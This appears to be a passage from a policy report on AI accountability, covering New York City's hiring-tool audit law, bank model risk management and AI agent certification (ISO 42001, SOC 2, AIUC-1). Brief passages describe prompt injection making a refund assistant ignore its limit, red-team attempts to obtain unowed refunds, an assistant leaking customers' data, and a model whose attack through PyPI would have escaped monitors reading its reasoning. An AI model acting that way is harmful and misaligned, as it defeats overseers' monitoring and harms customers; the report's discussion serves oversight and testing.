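In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

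These included doubts about audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted their results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced the HireVue reports with identical figures, but the numbers they report agree with DLA Piper's.

The 17 possible breaches are unproven, and one company can have several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. DCWP took the companies' names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore excludes any company that used a tool without an audit, and does not represent all employers.

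DCWP depended mainly on complaints to find such companies, but it received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). Some complaints may not have reached it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 telephone line, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place and told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

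DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had listed. The refusals matter because better complaint handling will not reveal an employer that publishes nothing and draws no complaints.

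### The case for a narrow measure

A narrow audit still has advantages. Disclosure gives applicants, journalists and courts information they would otherwise lack, and a fixed formula makes that information easier to check. Anyone with the number of applicants and selections for each group can recalculate an impact ratio, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a company manages its software responsibly. A small city agency can also enforce a rule about a calculation more easily than a general duty to be fair.

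The evidence supports part of this argument. Before the law, researchers could not have compared 116 audits. Researchers found ratios above 1 only because the rule defines the ratio. The Comptroller's staff found possible breaches in documents that DCWP had already reviewed, which suggests that an agency can enforce these requirements if it looks carefully.

The ratios are not yet comparable, though. One company's 0.85 may be based on its own applicants, another's on applicants to several other companies, and a third's on invented data. Disclosure has also done little for applicants. Wright and colleagues' students found the reports hard to locate and use. None of the three studies measured whether discrimination in hiring fell. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits.

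These problems are better reasons to repair the audit than to abandon the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the agency before using a tool, in a standard, machine-readable format, and that old reports stay available. They also recommend that audits report results at the cut-offs employers actually use. A register of audits would make missing renewals easy to spot. It would not reveal employers that have decided the law doesn't cover their tools, so the city would also need a definition of covered tools that doesn't depend on how much weight employers say they give to a score.

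### Audits against wider criteria

Local Law 144 sets a minimum, and an auditor can examine more than the impact ratios it requires. In a criterion-based audit, the auditor lists the requirements in advance, collects evidence for each and reports whether the company meets them. Besides the ratios, the criteria can cover governance (who is responsible for the tool and can change it) and risk assessment (how the company identifies the people the tool might harm).

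For the employer with a ratio of 0.8, the compulsory audit is complete once it has published the figures. An auditor with wider criteria would ask who saw the figures, whether that person could suspend the tool and what happened the last time a ratio was low. The auditor would also look for risks that the city's categories omit, such as a timed test that disadvantages people with certain disabilities. Meeting minutes, a record of a changed cut-off or a test with disabled applicants would count as evidence.

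Gerchick and colleagues want each audit report to name the people responsible, explain how the company makes decisions about bias, and cover characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy. They also cite a proposal by Lam and colleagues that auditors should state a conclusion, as financial auditors must. Lam and colleagues' organisation often carries out these audits.

An audit's conclusion is useful to readers only if they know what standard the auditor applied. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' study reported whether tools "passed" various criteria, even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published report in which that auditor failed a tool on any criterion. Companies may not publish failures, but either way an applicant learns little from a pass.

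Under wider criteria, a company can also get credit for having a committee, a risk register and a signed policy while its tool still selects women at half the rate of men. The most useful approach would combine a ratio that anyone can recalculate, a governance check of who must act on it, and a published reason whenever the company keeps a tool with a low ratio.

### Changes in 2026

The law had not changed by the summer of 2026, though Hoodline reports that a proposal to change the city's approach reached the City Council in May. In July, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, on the city's rules website, still listed the rule that took effect in July 2023. In August, the agency's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

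The agency that enforces the law has changed more than the law itself. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The agency also has a new research and analytics division, which could supply some of the technical skill that the Comptroller found lacking. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy relied partly on enforcing existing laws.

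The published ratios may have greater legal consequences under other laws than under Local Law 144. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* links the audits to an amendment to the state's Human Rights Law on practices that have unequal effects. An employer defending such a practice must show that it serves a business need that a less discriminatory practice could not meet. This could be hard to show for an employer that has published a ratio of 0.5 and done nothing about it.

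Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. The Justice Department has accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, of breaking civil rights law with guidelines that pressured employers to consider race in hiring, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. The city's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio, so employers in New York would still have to calculate and publish the ratio even if federal agencies stopped using the four-fifths rule.

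## Model risk management in banks

Large US banks do much of their model checking themselves, all year round, whereas New York's hiring law requires employers to use an outside auditor once a year. The banks employ staff to find faults in models that their colleagues built, and they call this model risk management. Model risk is the possibility that decisions based on a model's output will lose the bank money, either because the model is wrong or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

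### Which guidance is in force

For 15 years, banks based their model risk management on SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The consultancy Management Solutions says in its summary, *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, that the new guidance keeps the core of the 2011 framework but prescribes less.

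The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance covers AI that produces numerical estimates, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so each bank must decide how to control them through its own risk management.

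The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. On 4 November the OCC gave its own examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the new name for artificial intelligence under a recent executive order, so it includes ordinary chatbots. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks still have good reason to read it, because it shows what an examiner may ask.

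### Effective challenge and the three lines

The guidance centres on effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing for others to act on what they find. A validator who shares the developers' bonus is not independent, and a junior analyst lacks standing if nobody has to answer their report. OpenAI's expert testers lacked that standing when the company overruled their doubts about GPT-4o.

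Banks commonly divide model risk management into three lines. The first line is the business that runs the model, for example the lending department and its developers, who own the model and are responsible for its errors. The second line oversees risk and includes the group that validates models. The third line, internal audit, generally checks that this work was done rather than validating the model again. For example, an auditor might pick 20 models from the bank's list and check whether each was validated before it went into use, and whether anyone dealt with the faults found.

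The 2026 guidance describes these roles without using the term "three lines". The agencies consider that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where validators sit in the organisation, so a bank can place them close to developers if it manages the conflict of interest. This is reasonable, because a separate department can still approve every model it receives. But an outsider can check a reporting line in minutes, while judging rigour takes much longer. One useful sign is how often validators have made developers change or abandon a model, because years without a single case mean that the bank lacks effective challenge unless its developers are exceptionally good.

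### A credit model

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan will default within a year. It first enters the model in its inventory, a list of all models in use or under development that records each one's owner, version, purpose, data and known limits. The entry also names any other models that use the model's output. The bank may also use the estimates to calculate how much money to set aside for losses, in which case an error in them would affect both lending and the accounts.

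The bank then rates the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose. A model that decides $2 billion of lending is highly material. A model that forecasts how many people will visit a branch may be immaterial, in which case the bank only needs to list it, monitor its performance and notice if someone starts using it for something more important.

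Developers document their data, assumptions and tests in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to follow, and validators who did not build the model look for its weaknesses. They check whether the design makes sense, test the model on loans from a later period than the training data, and compare it with a simpler model. If they find that the training data has very few self-employed borrowers, they might approve the model on condition that the bank uses it only for borrowers who work for an employer and reports defaults every month. Validation normally comes before first use. If the business cannot wait, the guidance suggests telling users about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as a cap on its use.

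Once loans have run for a year, the bank can do outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. Say the model predicted an average default risk of 4% on 10,000 loans, or 400 defaults, and 460 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent, the number would typically vary by about

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20

If a model predicts 400 defaults among 10,000 loans and 460 occur, the excess of 60 is about three times the standard deviation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 500 loans, the same 15% excess would be 23 defaults instead of 20, which could easily be chance. These comparisons assume that defaults are independent, but a recession or a factory closure hits many borrowers at once. Chance variation is therefore wider than the calculation suggests, and it is sensible for validators to look at several years of results.

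A model can also predict the right total number of defaults and still be wrong about particular groups of borrowers. Suppose it predicts 100 defaults among 5,000 low-risk borrowers and 300 among 5,000 high-risk ones, and the actual numbers are 150 and 250. The total of 400 is right, but the bank is charging the safer group too little for its risk and the riskier group too much. Validators therefore compare predictions with outcomes in each risk band.

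If the error persists, the bank can rebuild the model, recalibrate it, or manually adjust its output, which is called an overlay. Here, an overlay might raise every estimate by 15% until a new version is ready.

A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants its credit model rejects would have repaid. If the model puts self-employed applicants' risk of default at 15% when it is really 5%, and the bank rejects everyone above 10%, none of them gets a loan and the bank has no repayment records that would expose the mistake. The bank can check by approving a small random sample of applicants just above the limit, but it has to accept some extra losses. Each result takes a year, so the bank also monitors earlier signs, such as missed payments in the first three months, and changes in who applies.

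The guidance has no separate section on retiring models. In practice, a bank can run the old and new models side by side, move every dependent model to the new one, and then remove access to the old one. It should keep the old model's documentation while any loan the model approved is outstanding, because a borrower or a court may ask how the bank made its decision.

### A customer-service assistant

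Suppose the same bank wants an assistant, built on a supplier's language model, to answer customers' questions about fees, cards and disputed payments. The guidance does not cover such an assistant, but the bank can try the same steps. The OCC (2026) intends its November framework to supplement existing model risk practices. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how a bank may adapt those practices to outputs that vary and models that suppliers keep updating.

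The inventory entry has to describe the whole system, including the model version, prompt, documents and tools. Morrison Foerster's summary adds what the assistant may and may not do, who can use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. A bank can easily leave systems out of the inventory, because a supplier may add an assistant to software the bank already has.

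The bank needs to rate the assistant more on what it can do than on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The April guidance's definition of a model leaves out most rule-based software, so a bank that used only its model inventory to find risky automation could miss the payment agent. The customer-service assistant's rating should rise sharply if the bank lets it waive fees or unblock cards as well as explain the rules.

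Validation becomes difficult because the supplier's training data is hidden. The guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still recommends that banks learn how a bought model works and what data went into it. A bank can often get a reasonable summary from a specialist firm that supplies a credit score, but it learns very little about a language model trained on a large part of the internet. It also cannot be sure that its test questions were absent from the training data, so questions about its own unpublished procedures are safer than questions from a public benchmark.

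The validators therefore have to judge the assistant mostly by its behaviour. The guidance permits this when a model's theory is hard to assess, suggesting comparison with other models instead. Validators can put the same questions to the assistant, a rival model and experienced staff. The answers show how the assistant behaves on those questions, whereas knowing a credit model's formula also helps validators predict how it will treat an unusual applicant.

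Supplier updates shorten the time each approval remains valid. If the bank changes the assistant every quarter, as most regulated companies in Cleanlab's survey did with their agents, and each full validation takes two months, the validators spend eight months of the year on one assistant. It is more practical to approve the assistant on condition that the bank reruns a regression suite after small changes and repeats the full validation only when the assistant gets a new underlying model or new powers. The bank should also name a fixed model version in its contract where the supplier offers one.

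Open-ended output makes monitoring harder too. Morrison Foerster's summary recommends watching both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and these need different methods. Suppose the assistant has 50,000 conversations a month and reveals another customer's details in five of them. Staff who read 500 random conversations have only about a 5% chance of seeing a leak. A program that searches every reply for account numbers that do not belong to the customer would do much better, and it needs no human judgement to detect that kind of leak.

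The bank can also put people in the loop, to approve an action before it happens, or on the loop, to watch and intervene. Approval suits fee waivers, but approving every answer would defeat the purpose of an assistant that handles thousands of simple questions. Someone who only watches must have the time and the means to stop an action.

The largest difference between testing a credit model and testing a customer assistant is that the bank later learns whether a borrower repaid, but has no comparable outcome for most of the assistant's answers. Complaints and repeat calls are weak substitutes, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. The bank can create outcomes for some answers. For example, if the assistant records each fee it quotes, a program can compare the quote with what the bank later charges. Experts have to judge a sample of the remaining answers,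 and their judgments are opinions rather than recorded facts like loan repayment.

### What supervisors and banks have disclosed

Supervisors are scrutinising banks' use of AI more closely. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group gave them a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

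These reports are good evidence that examiners now ask about AI, but they provide little evidence of how well banks validate it. Examination findings are confidential under US law, so the public mostly has to rely on what banks choose to disclose. Singapore's pilot gave no failure rate for Standard Chartered's email tool. Chime's compliance staff help write evaluations, but that does not show whether those evaluations catch serious errors.

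The footnote tells banks to apply their own governance to whatever the guidance leaves out, although some may have read the April exclusion as permission to do less. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also rejects that reading, and attributes the exclusion to the speed at which the technology changes. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* advises internal auditors to trace which decisions an excluded tool influences, whose data it uses and who approved it. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must now work out how to handle agents for themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but that period starts before ChatGPT existed, so the figure is a poor measure of the risk to any one bank.

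### Slow and heavy with documents

Critics of model risk management say it takes too long and creates too much paperwork. A bank that waits ten weeks to validate a new fraud model keeps using a worse one while criminals change their methods. The American Banker article on regulatory silence describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and credits its replacement with also recognising the risk of not using models at all.

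Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much a faulty model could cost. Suppose ten weeks without the new fraud model costs the bank $1 million. If one such model in 20 has a fault that would cost $30 million, and validation would catch it, validation saves $1.5 million on average, which is more than the delay costs. For a model whose worst fault would cost $100,000, the same delay would cost more than validation could save. Banks therefore have good reason to rate models first, and many complaints about slow validation are really about treating every model the same way.

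Regulators have accepted part of the criticism. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC has told community banks that they need not validate models every year, and its examiners will not criticise a bank solely for how often it validates them if its approach suits its risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a rule on unsafe practices and formal criticism of banks. The OCC (2026) wants examiners and banks to prioritise material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

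The argument for documentation is that it preserves knowledge of a model's limits that could otherwise be lost. If the developer leaves, a written record that a credit model's data included no self-employed borrowers can stop the next team from using it on them. Gaps in the paperwork can also appear long before any loss, so an examiner who waits for a material financial risk may act too late. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap the new limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. That warning is mainly about cyber threats, but it also applies to validation. Nobody has shown how many model failures the old paperwork prevented, so both sides rely on plausible examples.

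### The NIST framework, and what other industries can adopt

Organisations outside banking more often start from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary cross-industry guide that the US standards institute NIST first published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions, which correspond loosely to the steps banks follow.

| NIST function | What it covers | Closest steps in a bank |
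|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, an inventory of AI systems and plans for retiring them | Inventory and the three lines |
| Map | The system's purpose and setting, and the people it could affect | Statement of purpose and rating |
| Measure | Tests and metrics, with assessors who did not build the system | Validation and outcomes analysis |
| Manage | Whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first, and how to respond to failures or switch the system off | Approval with conditions, monitoring and retirement |

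The bank agencies' guidance and NIST's framework differ most in whose losses they cover. The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, so a creditworthy applicant whom the model wrongly rejects counts mainly as lost business, although separate laws forbid discrimination in lending. NIST's framework also covers harm to individuals, communities and the environment. It applies to generative AI too, and in 2024 NIST added a profile of the risks specific to that technology. But the framework's breadth makes it easy to follow superficially. A company can hold a workshop on each function and still have nobody with the power to stop a release. Neither document sets a pass mark or leads to a certificate, whereas organisations can be certified against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

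The shop with the refund assistant could use NIST's "map" function to list everyone a wrong answer might hurt, including customers who never complain. NIST's advice to record the risks that nobody can measure is also worth following, because an empty row in a test report is easy to mistake for a good result. The shop could also copy the banks' inventory, their rating by consequences and their practice of checking predictions against later facts, such as whether staff had to reverse a refund that the assistant approved.

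A small company cannot staff three separate lines, but it can still have effective challenge. The bank guidance allows outside parties to validate models, and two product teams can test each other's systems. At the shop, a finance manager who did not build the assistant and does not report to its developers could review the test results, provided the release cannot go ahead without that manager's signature.

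## Certificates for AI management and for AI agents

Few buyers of AI can examine a supplier's system as closely as a bank's validators examine a credit model. A retailer buying a refund assistant is more likely to ask the supplier for proof that someone else has examined it, and the supplier may send one of three documents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls, such as limits on who can open customer records. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular AI agent and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025.

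| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | A service provider's controls | A named AI agent |
| Who writes the criteria | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body | AIUC |
| Who examines | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | An audit firm reviews the controls and AIUC tests the agent |
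| Who oversees the examiner | A national accreditation body | State licensing boards and AICPA peer review | AIUC |
| Period | Three years, with yearly audits | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | 12 months, with tests every three months |

The supplier normally pays for the examination in all three cases.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the accreditation of certifiers

ISO and IEC wrote the standard but do not certify anyone against it. Certification bodies do that, and Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes their two-stage audit. Auditors first review the documents and design of the management system, then examine whether it works in practice. In the first stage, a company that sells a refund assistant might have to show a written AI policy, a risk assessment for the assistant and the name of the person responsible for it. In the second, an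 auditor might trace one complaint about a wrong refund through the records to see who dealt with it and whether the risk assessment changed.

The company largely sets its own targets. If it decides to accept wrong answers from its assistant to 5% of questions, measures the rate and acts when it rises, it can meet the standard. A retailer that would tolerate only 1% cannot tell from the certificate that the assistant is unsuitable. Each certificate also has a stated scope, which may be a single division or product line.

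National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and NABCB in India, check the certifiers. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires a certifier to look for threats to its impartiality from sources such as its ownership, management, finances and contracts. The certifier must consult interested parties about these threats and refuse the work if a threat is unacceptable, for example when the applicant is one of the certifier's own subsidiaries.

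Accreditation adds an outside body that can penalise a lax certifier, but the conflict of interest remains because certifiers are still paid by the companies they certify. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, so accreditation protects only buyers who insist on an accredited certificate.

### SOC 2 and its limits for AI

In a SOC 2 examination, the provider describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria. An accounting firm then tests the assertion and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers how they operated over a period, usually 6 to 12 months according to Fini, which sells customer-service agents.

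Suppose the refund assistant's supplier requires a manager to approve every change to the assistant's refund limit. The accountant might check 25 of the year's 300 changes for approval. If six of the 300 were unapproved, the sample would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. A Type 2 report lists any exceptions the accountant finds, so a retailer learns more by reading the results than by just checking that a report exists.

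Accounting firms also review one another's SOC 2 work under the AICPA's peer review programme, and the AICPA has given reviewers guidance on the risks in these engagements, as the Journal of Accountancy reports. But the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditors who compete for business by promising "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC's credibility.

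Zeltser also points out that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. An accountant could confirm that a manager approved every change to the refund limit without discovering that a cleverly worded message gets the assistant to ignore the limit. The criteria may change, since O'Bannon's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a draft update until 15 January 2027. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* describes separate proposals, also not final at the time, to revise the rules for such examinations.

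### A refund agent's route through AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is meant to cover those agent-specific risks. According to AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The response uses a refund agent as an example, so a supplier's refund assistant is a suitable example here.

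The supplier first chooses which agent to certify. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), written for the audit firm Schellman. The scope should list the model version, prompts, tools and permissions, because a certificate for an assistant that only looks up orders is of little use to a retailer buying a version that pays refunds.

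The supplier then has to put controls in place. The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 current requirements, some of them optional. For the refund assistant, the most important one is to restrict the agent to approved tools, check each call before it runs, cap transactions and log every call. Others cover leaks of one customer's data to another and a plan for when a false answer costs a customer money. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, so a certified agent may pay refunds that no person has approved.

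According to Sigman, AIUC's staff help the supplier find and fix gaps before testing the agent themselves. Sigman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

Six of the requirements call for third-party testing at least every quarter, covering attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's remit, invented facts, misuse of tools and any further risks the supplier has identified. With the refund assistant, the testers would try to get a refund they aren't owed or open another customer's order. Mindgard, which sells such testing, puts the library of test scenarios at more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), but notes that many are variants of the same attack and that their relevance depends on the agent's tools.

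The requirements specify how often to test but set no maximum failure rate. A retailer that sees only the certificate cannot tell whether attackers got no unauthorised refunds in the final tests or got a few that AIUC considered minor.

The auditor examines evidence such as the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits and its logs. AIUC advises banks to rely on records of what an agent did and to treat its written reasoning as unverified. This is sound advice because Anthropic found that monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its attack through PyPI.

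According to *AIUC-1 Certification Services* by Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba says suppliers fix the weaknesses that testing reveals before they are certified. This makes the agent safer, but the certificate then reflects the last round of tests. A retailer should also ask for the results of earlier rounds, because an agent that passed on its fourth attempt may have been lucky.

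The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC tests the agent again every quarter. If the supplier switches to a new model a week after a quarterly test, customers may use the new version for nearly three months before AIUC tests it, although AIUC-1 requires the supplier to test and approve important changes itself. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so buyers can't tell how soon it would lose its certificate. Zeltser advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results.

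The retailer still has to check its own set-up. AIUC acknowledges that a supplier's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the system properly. If the supplier tested the assistant with a refund limit of £100 and the retailer raises it to £1,000, the test results no longer apply to the system in use.

### KPMG's certificate

KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, which CFO Dive describes as an agent that interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. KPMG says the agent went through more than 900 technical tests covering hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that these tests found no critical or major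 vulnerabilities.

The announcement gives no failure rate, and Tahirkheli's statement does not rule out minor failures. Even a perfect result would be limited evidence about any one risk. If KPMG's agent were given 180 tests in each of five groups and passed them all, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its failure rate in each group at about 1.7%.

Some certified companies describe their certification more carefully than others. Tahirkheli said that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accounting firms with audits, announced that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". Fieldguide says it also has an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. AIUC itself says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety.

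KPMG also said it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape AIUC-1. In the same announcement, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "a broader assurance relationship" between the two firms. Practitioners can improve a standard by explaining what goes wrong in real use, but companies that already hold the certificate have little reason to ask for harder tests.

Other certified companies include the coding tool makers Cursor and Lovable, and in November the accounting software company BlackLine joined them. BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG and Fieldguide had each announced a first in their own category too. These announcements are good evidence that suppliers expect the certificate to help them sell, but little evidence of how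 the agents perform.

### One company with several roles

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the supplier decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business may be reluctant to examine the supplier closely. Similar problems affect SOC 2 and ISO certificates.

Zeltser's more serious objection is specific to AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

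AIUC has a conflict of interest when it assesses the refund assistant, because passing it may win AIUC a customer for years. If AIUC fails the assistant, the supplier may give up, and AIUC loses the chance to sell the supplier an insurance policy. A certifier accredited under rules like NABCB's would have to assess such financial ties and show an outside body how it dealt with them, but AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside accreditor.

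AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, did not insure the bonds they rated. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* names Beazley as the insurer behind AIUC's policies.

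AIUC's commission may include a bonus when claims are low. Suppose customers pay $1 million in premiums, and AIUC keeps 20% plus a quarter of whatever remains after claims. If claims come to $300,000, AIUC earns $200,000 plus a $125,000 bonus. If they reach $800,000, it earns only the $200,000. It earns the same if they reach $5 million, and the insurer bears the loss. An insurer that lost so much would probably end the arrangement, which gives AIUC a longer-term reason to be careful, but AIUC's immediate loss is only the bonus, which is small compared with the insurer's loss.

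The insurance is also optional. If a certified agent without a policy fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer, but it faces no insurance claim. Its argument is therefore strongest for insured customers such as the voice-software company ElevenLabs, which bought the first policy linked to AIUC-1.

AIUC declares its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 itself, because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. If its tests miss a type of attack, many certified agents could be vulnerable to it, much as Irregular's misconfiguration affected several AI developers.

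The conflict would be smaller if separate laboratories ran the tests and a national accreditation body approved the auditors. AIUC could still write the standard and sell insurance. The process would probably be slower and more expensive, and AIUC might find it harder to update its tests every quarter.

### What claims data could settle

Claims data could show whether AIUC's incentive works. Insurers would need to compare the number and cost of claims on certified agents with those on uncertified agents that have similar work, volumes and cover. Careful companies are more likely to seek certification and would probably have fewer claims anyway, so insurers would also have to adjust for this.

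Comparing certified agents with each other would avoid part of this problem. If agents that did badly in AIUC's first round of tests later produced more claims, the tests would be measuring something that matters in use. To show that it is strict, AIUC would also have to publish how many applicants it turned down and how many certificates it withdrew. Many claims on certified agents and almost no refusals would support Zeltser's criticism.

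Insurers would need many policies to tell whether certified agents lead to fewer claims. Suppose 5% of uncertified agents and 2.5% of certified ones lead to a claim each year. By the formula used earlier to compare two versions of a system, insurers would need about 900 policies of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to compare the cost of claims, since one very large claim can outweigh hundreds of small ones.

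In mid-2025, around the time AIUC launched, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions on AI risks because the market had no underwriting or claims data on them. AIUC therefore could not use claims data to show that certified agents fail less often. KPMG's figures cannot show this either, because they count tests of the agent, not failures in use.

Many losses may also be hard to identify. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI. If an agent gives a client bad advice, the insurer may record the claim as professional negligence without noting that an agent was involved. Insurance Business's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some insurers, including CFC,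 are adding explicit AI wording to their policies. This should make such claims easier to count.

The 90% figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study AIUC produced with co-authors including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also argues that insurers will struggle to keep pace with AI using their usual models, which rely on past losses. If so, claims on the agents of 2025 may be a poor guide to claims on the agents of 2027, and AIUC would have to keep publishing new data.

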